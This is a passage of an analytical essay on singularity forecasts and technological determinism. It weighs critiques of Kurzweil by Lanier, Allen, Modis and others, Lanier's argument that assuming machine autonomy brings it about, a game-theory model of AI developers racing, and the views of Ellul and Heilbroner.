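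He attributed Lanier's doubts to "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase for the way people absorbed in a difficult problem underestimate their field as a whole. In 1985, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish the job in fifteen years. It would have taken ten thousand years at a constant rate, but would take only fourteen with output doubling every year.

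But the biochemists knew how long the genome was. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, pointed out that nobody knows how much remains to be understood about the mind, because scientists do not know how the brain represents most kinds of thought. So even if progress is accelerating, nobody can work out when it will be complete. Lanier's argument seems the better one, at least against a plan that depends on understanding the brain.

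### What machine learning changed

The plan turned out not to matter much. Kurzweil had also mentioned, almost in passing, that neural networks and other "self-organizing" methods could behave in complex ways without the brittleness of hand-written rules. This remark has held up better than his timetable for brain scanning or Lanier's pessimism about software.

Lanier himself described an early success in machine translation. For three decades, AI researchers tried and failed to write a compact algorithm that could translate between two languages using two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere instead collected a huge number of existing translations and had a computer match new documents to them phrase by phrase. The results were neither artful nor always correct, but they were usable. Lanier called this "fantastic". This success undermines one of the main premises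 of his earlier essay, though he did not present it as a correction. Once a program learns from examples, faster computers and more data can improve it without anyone first finding the right rules. Today's language models take the same approach much further. They cope with misspellings and half-finished sentences that would have stopped an older program, and they also write programs.

His claim about fast and slow layers has held up even worse. Neural networks still run on conventional operating systems, very often Linux. The fast layer changed a great deal, from networks that recognised handwritten digits to networks that hold conversations, without requiring anyone to rewrite Linux.

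Other parts of the argument still hold. Fast processors still wait for slower memory, and a learned model runs alongside large amounts of ordinary code with the usual incompatibilities. Learned systems may also fail by giving a fluent wrong answer, which is harder to notice than a crash.

Lanier pointed out in a 2014 essay that translation services need fresh examples from millions of human translators every day, because slang and current events keep changing. These services look like freestanding machines, but they are partly a way of collecting other people's work, usually without paying them. A system that depends on a constant supply of human examples has not passed a critical point, however impressive it is. The dependence is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a machine can often check its own answers and learn from the result.

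### The complexity brake

For a long time, most specialists doubted that a critical point was near. Markoff (2016) reported in The New York Times that most AI researchers still discounted the idea of an intelligence explosion. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published one of the best-known statements of this doubt, "The Singularity Isn't Near", in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011.

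They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but not by about 2045, the date Kurzweil predicted. In passages quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they objected that the law of accelerating returns is only an assertion about past trends, and that such laws "will work until they don't". Like Lanier, they also thought faster hardware was not enough. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, lists the three ways they thought people might get the necessary software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

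Allen and Greaves believed that a "complexity brake" would slow efforts to understand the brain. According to The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so the task is "getting harder as we learn more". This is almost the reverse of Kurzweil's model, in which growing knowledge speeds up further learning. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* identifies how fast this understanding grows as a key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators.

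In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Kurzweil compared his law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas particle, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely, and he thought the overall trend in technology was similarly predictable even though individual inventions were not. The comparison is weak because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from assumptions about its particles that they have tested in many other ways, while Kurzweil inferred his law from the trend it is supposed to explain.

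Kurzweil had a stronger answer on complexity. Allen and Greaves had suggested that every structure in the brain is unique. Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to hold so many separate designs, so the brain must contain a lot of repetition. He estimated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms, and argued that understanding how one worked would be a start on understanding the rest. He also denied wanting to simulate a whole brain neuron by neuron without knowing what its parts do.

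Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

Later events favoured Cannon's general point, though not the method he had in mind. Engineers built today's language models by training networks on enormous amounts of text, without a theory of human thought and without scanning anybody's brain. Researchers are still trying to find out how the models work. Allen and Greaves had claimed that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". They were wrong about many abilities that machines now have, including some that they probably had in mind. Allen's examples of what AI could not do included inferring that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A commenter in the 2011 forum discussion *Why the singularity is hard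 and won’t be happening on schedule* guessed that once a machine could do this, human-level AI would probably not be far off. Language models now make such inferences easily, and people still disagree about how far off human-level AI is.

The brake could still apply to AI research, even though that research doesn't require understanding the brain. If each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find, β is high and the feedback factor falls.

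### Curves that level off

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has argued for many years that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of an S-curve for an exponential, and he has since returned to the future of AI in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The mistake is easy to make because the two curves start out almost the same. An S-curve follows the equation dI/dt = kI(1 − I/M), where I is the growing quantity and M is its ceiling. While I is small compared with M, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential.

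The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 31,700 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 512,000 | 999 |

After five years, even someone with quite good measurements could not tell these curves apart, although one has already gone through half of its total doublings. A record of smooth exponential growth is therefore poor evidence about where the growth will stop.

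Kurzweil replied that he expected every technology to follow an S-curve, with a new one taking over as the old one leveled off. The disagreement is then about the combined curve, which he accepted must also level off eventually. Modis's objection is most effective against people who extend a trend for decades without explaining why it should continue. It is less effective against the idea of a critical point, because the ceiling might be far above human ability. Machines could improve themselves explosively for several years before leveling off, and their progress would still follow an S-curve.

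In his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", the writer Kevin Kelly also attacked Kurzweil's use of exponential growth. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* by comparing the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, where densities are finite but large enough to make it hard to see past. But if the singularity is just the limit of what people can foresee, it may move away as they approach and learn more, like the horizon at sea.

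### Progress that stays inside the computer

The economist John Quiggin argued that people who spend their lives with computers mistake the speed of their own field for the speed of technology in general. He made the argument in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he reposted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) because the review already contained the analysis he wanted for the current debate about AI and economic growth. His copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, he said, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time, while anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and often travelling more slowly. In his view, nothing from the previous few decades of biotechnology had come close to penicillin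 or the contraceptive pill.

Kurzweil had already replied to Lanier that people had less need for faster transport because they could increasingly meet through a screen. This is partly right, but it doesn't address shipping a book or driving to work. Quiggin noted that believers also had a more drastic answer, that nobody will care about slow cars once people can send their minds places at the speed of light. That answer assumes the singularity in order to explain away evidence against it.

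The subtitle of the repost jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. The joke is fair about the field, but it doesn't fit Kurzweil, whose date has barely changed. In 2001 he expected human-level software in about 2030, and he now expects it in 2029, though he may well be wrong.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general account of AI on the gap between inventing a technology and using it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limits. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program, for example, has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to gain much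 from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work around them.

This is a strong argument against a sudden transformation of daily life soon after a breakthrough, but a much weaker one against a critical point, because machines might improve other machines inside a few laboratories long before hospitals change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research has slow stages too, since some knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world. But a company that develops AI can use its own product immediately, without waiting for regulators or cautious customers, so the usual reasons for slow adoption apply least where believers expect the feedback to start.

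### The comparison with religion

Other critics focus less on the forecast than on the people who make it. In *The Religion of Technology*, the historian David Noble (1997) traced the hope of transcendence through machines back to medieval Christianity, when some monks came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost. Robert Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, used *Apocalyptic AI* to compare the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. He found that both describe a corrupt or inadequate world about to give way to a perfect one, where the saved receive new and better bodies, which in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books are machines or software.

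Lanier had already compared the sixth belief to religion in 2000, when he called it an "eschatology", a doctrine about the end of the world, and described attempts to prove that computers could be conscious as the modern version of proving that God exists. In 2014 he wrote that people who have rejected traditional religion await a threshold much like the end of days, after which a new being will gain supreme power over the world. In his account, ordinary people serve this being by supplying it with data, while the profits go to whoever owns the computers. He compared this to telling labourers that they were building the pyramids for a deity when they were building them for an elite. He still liked many of the believers and did not object to the algorithms. He blamed the "mythology" around the algorithms for harm that included repeated cycles of overpromising and disappointment, which had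 ended many researchers' careers.

Kurzweil invites the comparison with religion by calling the direction of evolution spiritual. He thought it led towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, qualities that people have described God as having without limit. His motives are also personal. His father died of a heart attack at 57. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil spent some time after college thinking about how to bring the dead back to life, and is certain that his father will soon return.

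More recent critics see the belief as part of an ideology that serves particular interests. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) group together seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to improve human nature with technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the interests of future generations. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics and drive much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Members of these movements often disagree, even about whether anyone should build AGI, so it is doubtful how far a single ideology explains what they do.

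In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence is "a strategy for power". He says that executives who warn of a catastrophe make themselves look indispensable and draw attention away from harms that already exist. His examples include warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates and low-paid workers who look at images of abuse all day to train content filters. He compares the theoretical writing on superintelligence to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but disconnected from how engineers developed AI, though he grants that it clarified some questions about control. His history is less reliable, since he credits von Neumann with the idea that machines could improve their own design, which does not appear in Ulam's account of his conversation with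 von Neumann.

O'Sullivan may be right about who benefits, but his explanation is hard to test because it fits opposite actions. By his account, an executive who speeds up is chasing profit, and one who asks everyone to slow down, as Amodei did in 2026, is posing as humanity's guardian. A company's interests can also explain why it repeats a claim without showing whether the claim is true. For example, an oil company has an interest in saying that the world will need oil next year, which is true.

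The belief's resemblance to religion doesn't show that it is false, either. People told religious stories about flight for thousands of years, and flight still turned out to be possible. Kurzweil's grief makes him badly want his conclusion to be true, which is a good reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't make a graph of computing costs wrong.

### Why missed dates have not ended the belief

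The comparison is more useful for explaining why the belief has lasted. Good's dates, 1978 and 2000, both passed without an intelligence explosion. O'Sullivan observes that since at least the mid-twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks the moving date is convenient because it is close enough to justify huge investments but too distant for anyone to be held to account.

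Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, explain how belief in the thinking machine can persist without anyone scheming to promote it. They call the thinking machine a "technological myth", meaning a set of beliefs that spreads through a culture and affects what people do, whether or not it is true. They take no position on whether such a machine is possible. The myth survived the 1970s, when funders cut their support and many researchers stopped calling their work AI, and the failure of large government programmes in the 1980s. Ballatore and Natale think that disputes about AI helped to sustain it. A failed project shows only that nobody has built a thinking machine yet, so the question of whether one is possible stays open, and each new argument between believers and sceptics brings it back to public attention. They compare this to parapsychology,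 the study of supposed psychic powers, which is also sustained by controversy, although they consider AI's results far more impressive.

Parapsychologists have little to show for a century of work, whereas computers now do many things that sceptics once offered as examples of what they could not do. So someone who postpones a forecast because progress was real but slower than expected isn't behaving like a member of a sect whose prediction of the end of the world has failed. Good's second missed date is also weaker evidence than it looks, because he said only that a machine before 2000 was "more probable than not", which allows for an almost even chance that he would be wrong.

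A fairer test is whether believers say in advance what would change their minds. Vinge did, writing that if he was wrong, people would see hardware improvements level off. The claim that "AGI is coming", with no date or definition, fails this test because no observation could count against it.

Sceptics can also make claims that can't be proved wrong. Kurzweil complained that once a machine achieves some goal of AI, people stop calling it AI, so critics can always point to whatever remains. Lanier made a prediction that could prove wrong. He wrote in 2000 that computers would not become superintelligent engineers if the previous half century of software was any guide to the next. Half of that time has now passed, and by his own account of machine translation, programmers had begun to depart from the earlier pattern before he made the prediction.

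## The argument that assuming autonomy brings it about

Lanier could be wrong about software and still be right that believing in a critical point does harm. Near the end of his essay, he wrote that treating technology as if it were autonomous is "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". He continued, "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." He offered little argument for either claim, but both were still in circulation in November 2008, during the financial crisis, when Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008) carried a press item that repeated them in a debate about the power of computers over people's finances.

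The two sentences make different claims, though they sound like a single thought. One is that people who think nobody can steer technology stop trying, and it then goes somewhere nobody chose. The other is that a machine's "autonomy" means only that the people in charge of it have stopped taking responsibility.

The claim that assuming machine autonomy brings it about could turn out to be false. A country might have strict, effective regulators even if many of its people were fatalistic about technology, or its people might lose control of a technology while insisting that they were in charge.

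The claim about meaning has counterexamples. A spacecraft landing on Mars has to steer itself because radio signals take minutes to reach it from Earth, but its engineers have not abdicated responsibility for it. A loan officer who approves whatever a printed table permits has given up his responsibility, but nobody would call the table autonomous. Lanier's sentence works better as a moral rule that people may not blame a machine for what they let it do. He probably meant something like this, since he had just written that individual people would be responsible for whatever happened.

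### Who controls the nanobots

Lanier also discussed the fear that "nanobots", microscopic robots, would take over the world. He thought three outcomes were most likely. The nanobots might be everywhere but run old software such as Linux. They might evolve no faster than natural organisms and so do very little for millions of years. Or they might soon do new things but depend on people. He concluded that in all these cases "humans will be in control, for better or for worse".

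This is a problem for his argument, because if people stay in control in every likely case, the prophecy never comes true. The best repair is to distinguish being able to control something from actually controlling it. A sleeping driver could steer if he woke up, but nobody is steering. Similarly, people might keep the power to direct their machines but stop using it.

That makes Lanier consistent, but it also makes the prophecy less than "ultimate". Merton's bank stayed ruined after the rumour made it fail, whereas a sleeping driver can wake up. The damage lasts only if something becomes hard to undo while nobody is paying attention. Lanier's own idea of lock-in could explain how that happens, since a city that lets roads spread by default cannot easily reverse this later.

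All three outcomes also depend on his view that software would stay poor. If machines learn to do new things without human help, people who have stopped supervising them may be unable to resume. His warning about abdication therefore matters more if his forecast about software is wrong.

### Weizenbaum, Melman and Winner

The argument was already at least a generation old. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a version of it in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage quoted in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, an essay in the newsletter The Convivial Society, he called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". It relieves everyone who believes it of responsibility, he wrote, "but in fact there are actors". He described a university officer who made a policy decision that many students and teachers opposed on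 moral grounds, then defended it in public by asking what good a moral stand would have done.

According to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible. He distinguished deciding, a calculation that a programmer can in principle automate, from choosing, which takes human judgment. He thought computers should never make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom. His argument would therefore hold even if software became good, unlike Lanier's argument about nanobot scenarios.

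But people take a tranquillizer when they are already uneasy. The officer may have made his decision for ordinary reasons and called it inevitable only afterwards, in which case the belief excused his decision but did not cause it. The political theorist Langdon Winner gives a grimmer example in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), where he quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who partly blamed runaway technology for the crimes of the Nazi government. Speer said this after the war, at his trial and in his memoirs, and it would be strange to suppose that the theory had led him to do what he did.

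Winner also quotes an objection to his own subject that closely resembles Lanier's. In *Pentagon Capitalism*, Seymour Melman called it "self-defeating" to see people as captives of their weapons. "Men may be captives, but only of other men", he wrote. He argued that imagining a Frankenstein weapons system makes it harder to do anything about the arms.

Winner took the idea of autonomous technology more seriously than Melman did. He noticed that scholars often believed both that nothing can stop technical progress and that people freely choose each step of it, without seeing the conflict. Clark Kerr, who wrote about industrial society, declared arguments against industrialisation in general "futile" and described how employees learned from changes in their work that it was futile to resist. The political scientist Myron Weiner thought social scientists should ask how to speed up modernisation.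 Winner remarked that such scholars seemed to lose their neutrality when they faced something they considered inevitable, and then felt obliged to help bring it about.

Winner found the abdication argument among critics of technology as well. In his summary, they thought that technical progress followed a fixed path largely because "human agents have abdicated their essential role", but they did not blame a mistaken theory alone. Winner asked whether an obsessive attachment to technical change had worn away people's ability to choose anything except the next step. If it has, correcting the belief will not restore control, just as a heavy smoker will not stop because someone tells him he is free to.

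Twenty-one years later, Winner was blunter in *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), a column for MIT Technology Review. He announced a "law of self-fulfilling prophecy", under which a technological trend will probably become impossible to resist once everybody believes that it is. He feared that the people who ought to decide how schools, clinics, workplaces and homes use technology would "abdicate their civic responsibility" because they would see no point in fighting the inevitable. The column appeared two and a half years before Lanier's essay, which also uses the verb "abdicate" but mentions neither Winner nor Weizenbaum.

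As an example, Winner pointed out that household refrigerators run on electric motors, not natural gas, because the electric power industry had influenced consumers' choices decades earlier. This is good evidence that things could have gone differently, but it doesn't support his law, because the power companies won through commercial influence, and Winner did not claim that anybody had thought the electric refrigerator inevitable. A better example is an article in *Forbes* about tracking devices. Its author feared that they might make everyone a slave of the state, but she did not call for new laws and concluded that "the damned thing is practically here".

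The column also relied on historians and sociologists, who, according to Winner, considered talk of inevitability laughable. He later grew impatient with them. In an essay quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), he granted that their methods were useful for reconstructing past choices, but called them "distinctly impotent" for dealing with present ones.

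### From a promise to a requirement

None of these writers explained in much detail how a belief about technology turns into a fact. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente, who developed some of his ideas with Arie Rip, did. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people convert promises into requirements, and used the worldwide race for high-definition television as one of his cases. The process goes roughly like this:

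1. Researchers or a company promise something attractive but vague.
2. Other people take the promise seriously enough to ask what the technology would have to do, so its promoters list particular functions.
3. The list justifies a budget, a team and some protection from demands for immediate results.
4. Rivals and suppliers notice the activity and make plans that assume it will succeed. A function that was optional at the start is now one that the team must deliver.
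5. The results lead to a new and more specific promise, and the cycle begins again.

The gap between the promise and the actual technology may shrink with each round, though it doesn't always. The subtitle of van Lente's later chapter "Forceful Futures" (2000) describes this process as "From Promise to Requirement". A familiar example is chip makers treating Moore's law as a timetable.

This cycle does not require anyone to believe that the outcome is inevitable. A supplier may privately doubt the promise and still prepare for it because its customers are preparing. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, describe how promises make a new technology seem necessary, or at least highly desirable, and align many people's expectations. Once enough of them have planned for the same future, not building it becomes more expensive than building it.

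Promises about a technology can also delay it. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines drug delivery and organic and large-area electronics, two fields in which people expected a great deal of nanotechnology. Broad, open-ended promises strongly influenced policy debates, but companies couldn't tell from them which products anyone would buy. Companies were therefore reluctant to invest in anything concrete and waited for one another to move first, which may have delayed the future they had been promised. If this is typical, a promise has to be specific enough to have a deadline that someone could miss, and "a thousand dollars of hardware will match the brain in 2020" should attract more investment than "the singularity is coming".

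Even when the cycle works, it explains only part of what Lanier feared. Investment may bring a powerful machine sooner without weakening people's control over it. For people to lose control, something else must also happen, such as regulators giving up or engineers designing systems that leave no role for people.

### Giving up, and building people out

Belief in an unstoppable technology does not always make people passive, though Winner's worry about citizens who stop trying is plausible. In his Technology and Society article, the historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses a video lecture that the American senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. Zachary reads it as thoroughly deterministic, since Sanders presents AI as a force that acts on society from outside. Yet Sanders also proposed much higher taxes on the rich and a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. He treated the arrival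 of AI as settled but its consequences as open to change. Zachary complains that people who think this way only put up "guardrails" and never ask who should design the "motor". The danger seems to be that the belief narrows what people try to change, rather than that it makes them generally apathetic.

Alarm may even lead governments to do too much. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that ideas, laws and institutions shape history more than machines do. His examples include the mass collection of mobile phone records, which he considers ineffectual. He thinks prophets who spread panic about suitcase bombs and homemade bioweapons helped bring such measures about, because governments felt pressed to show they were doing something. The prophecies affected what people did, as Lanier would expect, but they led governments to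 do more rather than less.

Designers have a more direct influence, because other people have to use what they make. Lanier complained about features in Microsoft Word and PowerPoint that guessed what the user wanted to type. Almost everyone he asked hated them, and no Microsoft engineer he met could turn them off completely on his computer, although this was supposed to be possible. He blamed the belief in AI. Designers who expect software to become intelligent tolerate its present faults, and they build it to act for users before it understands them. The loss of control here is trivial, but a designer's expectations about the future were enough to cause it, without any superintelligence. Lanier's Turing-test example, in which people make themselves stupid so that software looks smart, is similar.

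Institutions can bring about the spread of AI by making its use mandatory. The Convivial Society reports that Ohio State University was requiring students to use AI and that Purdue University was making "AI competency" a condition of graduation. The newsletter calls this "manufactured inevitability" and says it is odd that people who claim to be certain of the outcome spend so much money and power securing it.

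The point is a good one, but it doesn't show that the promoters are insincere. A company may be certain that AI will spread but unsure of its own share of the profits. A university may expect employers to demand AI skills. Marxists who thought revolution was inevitable still organised for it. It also matters little whether the promoters believe what they say, since a graduation requirement affects students who have never thought about inevitability.

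### Two developers and the choice to race

Of the ways that assuming autonomy could bring it about, competition seems the most inevitable, because each competitor can truthfully say it would have preferred another outcome. A small example shows when belief causes a race and when it doesn't.

Suppose two companies can each race to build a powerful AI system or wait until they know more about how to control it. Each number is the value of one combination of their choices to the company making the decision.

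| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be one company's estimate of the chance that the other will race. On average, waiting is worth 4(1 − p) + 0p, which is 4 − 4p, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, which is 3 − p. Racing is better when 3 − p is more than 4 − 4p, which is when p is above one third.

If each company puts the chance that the other will race at 20 percent, waiting is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both wait and get 4. If each puts the chance at 50 percent, waiting is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so both race and get only 2. The machines, the market and the companies' aims are the same in both cases, and only the beliefs differ. Each belief also proves correct, so a company that raced because it feared its rival would race will probably conclude that it judged the situation well.

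A company doesn't need to be very suspicious of its rival to race. Even if it thinks the rival will probably wait, a 40 percent chance that it won't is enough.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because whoever finishes first takes the whole market. Racing is then worth 5 − 3p, which is more than 4 − 4p whatever p is. A company will race if it is sure its rival will wait, because it gets 5 instead of 4, and also if it is sure its rival will race, because it gets 2 instead of 0. Both companies end up with 2, whatever they believed about each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the earlier version a stag hunt. Someone who saw only the race could not tell which game the companies were in.

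The Convivial Society suggests that the rhetoric of inevitability drives the adoption of AI, and that the logic of the prisoner's dilemma and the arms race makes it worse. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, the rhetoric would make no difference, because the companies would race without it. Vinge claims that a country that forbids automation only lets somebody else get there first, which amounts to giving racing alone a payoff of 5, whereas Lanier's argument works best if that payoff is 3.

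In an intermediate case, where racing alone is worth 3.5, a company races if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the other will. If racing alone is worth 3.9, a chance of about one in twenty is enough. As the reward for racing alone grows, the companies must trust each other more if they are to hold back.

Beliefs about the size of the prize can matter even when beliefs about the rival do not. Suppose racing alone is really worth 3, but both companies think it is worth 5. Both race and get 2, and because neither has raced alone, neither finds out that it was wrong. The forecast of a critical point could have this effect, because someone who expects the first self-improving machine to leave every competitor behind has a reason to think the prize is very large.

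The two versions need different remedies. When the payoff for racing alone is 3, the companies need good evidence about each other, such as inspections, and once they trust each other, neither gains by cheating. When the payoff is 5, trust is not enough, but a rule that takes 2 away from anyone who races alone would bring it back to 3. The companies can't escape the race in this version by thinking differently, but governments could change the rules, so even here technology is not running itself.

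The atomic bomb shows how a belief about a rival can start a race in which the rival does not seriously compete. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had mostly written. It warned that a nuclear chain reaction might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible, urged faster experiments, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Zachary recounts in Technology and Society that the letter helped start the American bomb project, whose scientists meant to build a bomb before Germany did. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one, and Einstein later regretted signing the letter.

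The belief about Germany changed what the United States did, but it was not self-fulfilling, because it turned out to be mostly wrong. The prediction that such bombs were coming did come true, and the people who took the warning seriously built them. It is much harder to say whether they fulfilled a prophecy or only hastened something that another government would have done anyway.

### Three conditions

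Biggs's requirement that a belief make itself true has three parts, and Lanier's argument holds in a particular case only if all of them are true:

1. The belief changes what people do.
2. What they do changes the outcome.
3. Without the belief, the outcome would have been different.

The third claim doesn't follow from the others. If a rumour makes depositors rush to withdraw their money from a bank that has already lost it in bad loans, the rush closes the bank on Wednesday, but the bank would have closed by the end of the month anyway. In technology, the equivalent of the bad loans is another company or country that would have built the same thing slightly later.

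Speer's excuse fails the first condition, because the theory seems to have come after the deeds. The race in which acting alone is worth 5 also fails it, at least with respect to the companies' beliefs about each other.

In 1976, according to Pinker, Weizenbaum warned Pinker's class of graduate students not to work on automatic speech recognition, because he could think of no use for it except government surveillance. He was wrong about the uses, and by 2001 Kurzweil was telling Lanier about dictation programs that cost $50. Weizenbaum was also asking individuals to refuse to build something that others were free to build, and one refusal in that situation accomplishes very little. He might have answered that this misses the point, since he held that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself.

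The third condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can rerun history without the belief. The closest substitute is to compare places with similar machines and different ideas. Pinker tries this for political repression. He argues that if technology determined repression, the most technically advanced countries would be the least free, but they usually score highest on indexes of democracy and human rights, while many technically backward dictatorships jail or kill their critics. The comparison is loose, since wealth might help to explain both the technology and the freedom. Still, it is reasonable evidence that the same devices can lead to very different outcomes, as Lanier's argument requires. It does not show that belief in inevitability causes the difference.

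### Whether disbelief is safer

Lanier said his reasoning showed a "pragmatic advantage to holding an anti-AI belief", because people who believe in AI are more likely to put up with bad software. This is a reason to hold the anti-AI belief whether or not it is true, and quite a good one when the software is poor and the worst result is an irritating word processor.

It is a worse reason if machines become very capable, because someone who is sure that people will stay in charge may also stop checking. Pinker, who is confident of this, writes that a machine with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people worked to give it control of much of the engineered world, and that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. He is right that machines could gain control only through human decisions, as Lanier also thought. But people might hand over control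 in small, profitable steps, believing at each step that they could take it back. And where racing alone has a payoff of 5, each company has a reason to ignore the advice not to build a doomsday computer.

A forecast can avoid both mistakes if it is conditional. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whom many readers take for the purest believer in autonomous technology, told his American readers that events would go as he described unless people pulled themselves together and asserted themselves, or something else decisive intervened. Winner quotes the passage. Melman's objection has much less force against such a warning, because readers learn from it that their own inaction is one of the causes.

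## The case that technology has a momentum of its own

In Ellul's warning, people could still assert themselves. But people can lose control of a technology without believing it is inevitable. A government may buy a weapon it dislikes because its neighbour has bought one. Money already spent can also keep a system in use that nobody would choose today. If competition and sunk investment matter more than beliefs, telling people they are free to choose won't change much, and Lanier's self-fulfilling prophecy explains only a small part of the loss of control.

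Writers who argue that technology is in some sense autonomous make different claims, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others. Ellul thought that people had come to judge methods only by their efficiency. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought that inventions arrive in a fixed order, while the historian Thomas Hughes thought that technical systems become harder to redirect as they grow. Kevin Kelly compares technology as a whole to a living thing. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, argues that rivalry weeds out societies that refuse useful technology.

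### Ellul and the most efficient method

Ellul wrote about "technique", meaning all the methods people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency. It includes accounting, advertising and military drill as well as machines. His book *The Technological System* has separate chapters on technique's autonomy, its "self-augmentation" and its "automatism".

Self-augmentation means that techniques create both the need and the means for more techniques. Cars, for example, led to traffic lights, driving tests and motor insurance. Automatism concerns the choice between methods. Once engineers have shown that one bridge design carries the same load with less steel, the choice seems settled. They could still choose the worse design, but only that choice would need explaining.

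*In and Out of Control*, a philosophical paper comparing Ellul with Heidegger, calls this a naturalistic theory because it relies on ordinary professional habits and needs no spirit inside the machines. Its weak point is the word "efficient", which means nothing until somebody decides what to measure. A hospital can be efficient at curing patients or at emptying beds, and whoever picks the measure makes a real choice.

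Ellul also thought that technique lacked feedback to correct its mistakes. According to the summary *Ellul and Technique*, it cannot yet control its own errors, though it may be developing the ability. In Wiener's terms, it is a furnace without a thermostat. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds that recent scenarios where people gradually lose power to AI include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the protests, laws and conflicts that might slow the process. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause a social upheaval before such AI exists.

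### Inventions in a fixed order

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that the steam-mill followed the hand-mill because there is "one and only one grand avenue of advance". His evidence was that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead, and that experts can predict in general terms what it will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

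Heilbroner argued that an invention depends on existing knowledge and on what other industries can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven device in antiquity, but only as a toy. Even in the eighteenth century, Watt and Boulton struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder, and a steam industry could not develop until metalworking improved. Heilbroner admitted that he knew of no empirical studies of the question and that his evidence was far from proof.

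He also limited the claim to societies that want to develop such technology. Under his claim, a country therefore can't skip a step in the order of inventions, but it doesn't have to take the next one.

Heilbroner was more cautious about how machines affect society. A steam-powered factory needs workers in one place at fixed hours, whoever owns it, and the Soviet Union had factories much like capitalist ones. He expected computers to bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", but would not say whether these people would work for a capitalist or a commissar. He called this view "soft determinism", borrowing the phrase from William James.

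He was trying to defend part of Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord. The remark is doubtful history. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills, because central water-mills made it easier to collect dues. If so, the influence ran both ways, since the lords helped decide which kind of mill people used.

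### Kelly's technium

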